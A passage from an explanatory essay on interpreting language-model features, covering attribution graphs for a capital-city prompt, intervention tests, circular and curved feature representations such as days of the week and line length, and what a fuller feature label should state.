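1. Features for capitals and for states become active.
2. A feature for Texas becomes active.
3. These features make "Austin" more likely as the next word.

The labels "capital", "state" and "Texas" would also fit the question "Which state has Austin as its capital?", whose answer is Texas. The arrows in the graph distinguish the two questions by showing Texas as a step towards the answer. Each label can be short because the graph shows how the labelled parts are connected.

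We can also test the graph's predictions by intervening on the features. Suppose we suppress the Texas feature and activate one for California in its place, leaving the word "Dallas" in the prompt. If the graph is right, the model should now favour "Sacramento". If the model has merely memorised that "Austin" goes with "capital" and "Dallas", the swap should make little difference. Suppressing the capitals feature instead should make "Austin" less likely, but the model should still output something else about Texas.

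This test is harder to run if several features respond to Texas, because changing only one of them might do nothing. The experimenter would then have to treat them as a group, and the label "Texas" for that group would need checking like any other. The graph for Dallas also describes a single prompt. It would support a general rule, such as "find the state, then its capital", only if the same steps appeared for other cities, preferably ones that weren't used to choose the labels. Grindrod says only that graphs of this kind go some way towards revealing something like a thought process.

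### Circles and curves

Sometimes no division into separately labelled features gives a good description. Suppose that a model represents the days of the week as seven points spaced evenly around a circle, with Monday at $(1,0)$. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day $k$ is at

$$\bigl(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\bigr).$$

A feature along the horizontal axis would have strength 1 on Monday, about 0.62 on Tuesday and Sunday, and zero on the other days once negative values are set to zero. The label "Monday" would be roughly right but would leave out Tuesday and Sunday. Another autoencoder might find a direction halfway between Wednesday and Thursday, which doesn't match any single day.

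The two coordinates together have a simple meaning, because counting forward $n$ days turns the circle by $n$ sevenths:

$$(x,y)\ \longmapsto\ (x\cos\theta-y\sin\theta,\ x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta),\qquad \theta=\tfrac{2\pi n}{7}.$$

Four days after Saturday (day 5), for example, is day 9, which is the same point on the circle as day 2, Wednesday. A larger dictionary might have a separate feature for each day, and all seven labels could be true. But someone who had only the labels would need a table of 49 entries to work out which day falls a given number of days after another, whereas the circle lets them use one rule.

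A curve raises a slightly different problem. Suppose that a model keeps track of how many characters it has written on a line, so that it knows when to start a new one. It might have one feature that peaks at 30 characters and another that peaks at 40, with each fading to zero ten characters away from its peak. At 33 characters, their strengths would be 0.7 and 0.3. "About 30 characters" and "about 40 characters" are both accurate labels, but neither gives the count. Taken together, the strengths do:

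$$0.7\times 30+0.3\times 40=33.$$

Here the features can keep their labels if the description adds the rule for averaging them. On the circle, the labels depend on an arbitrary choice of axes, so it is better to describe the whole plane.

Mathematicians call smooth shapes like these manifolds, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) examines how well autoencoders handle them. Manifolds are one possible reason for the unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. Those features individually fail the stability condition, but the part of the activation space they share across runs might meet it.

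### What a fuller label would state

A label that met these conditions would state what activates a feature, what the feature does, which other features change its effect, and where the general description fails. Researchers have already found examples of each, though not all for the same feature:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Active mainly on apostrophes |
| Effects | Makes a following "s" more likely, as in "let's" |
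| Companions | Directs attention to an earlier token only if a matching feature is active there |
| Exceptions | Active on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", where another feature takes over |

We need separate evidence for what activates a feature and for what the feature does. Ablating the three apostrophe features one at a time might show what each does, but collecting more passages with apostrophes wouldn't.

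Most features are active alongside dozens of others on any one token, and listing them all would make the label useless. The label needs to mention only those that change what the feature does. Researchers can find these by measuring the feature's effect with and without each of the others, as in the test for interactions between pairs. Many features may have none, and then a short label that describes the feature alone is enough. For the attention features that Liu and Deng studied, a label would mostly have to describe the other features.

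Zadrozny's counting of symbols helps to decide how many exceptions to include. In the grammar with "kick bucket", the idiom has its own line, which takes 18 symbols and keeps the rules for the other 999 phrases brief. The exception for "short" is similarly worth stating because a few words correct the label wherever "short" occurs. If a feature needed hundreds of such exceptions, it would be better to look for a different feature, or for a group of features that is easier to describe together. For days of the week on a circle, the label would belong to the plane and include the rule for counting forward.
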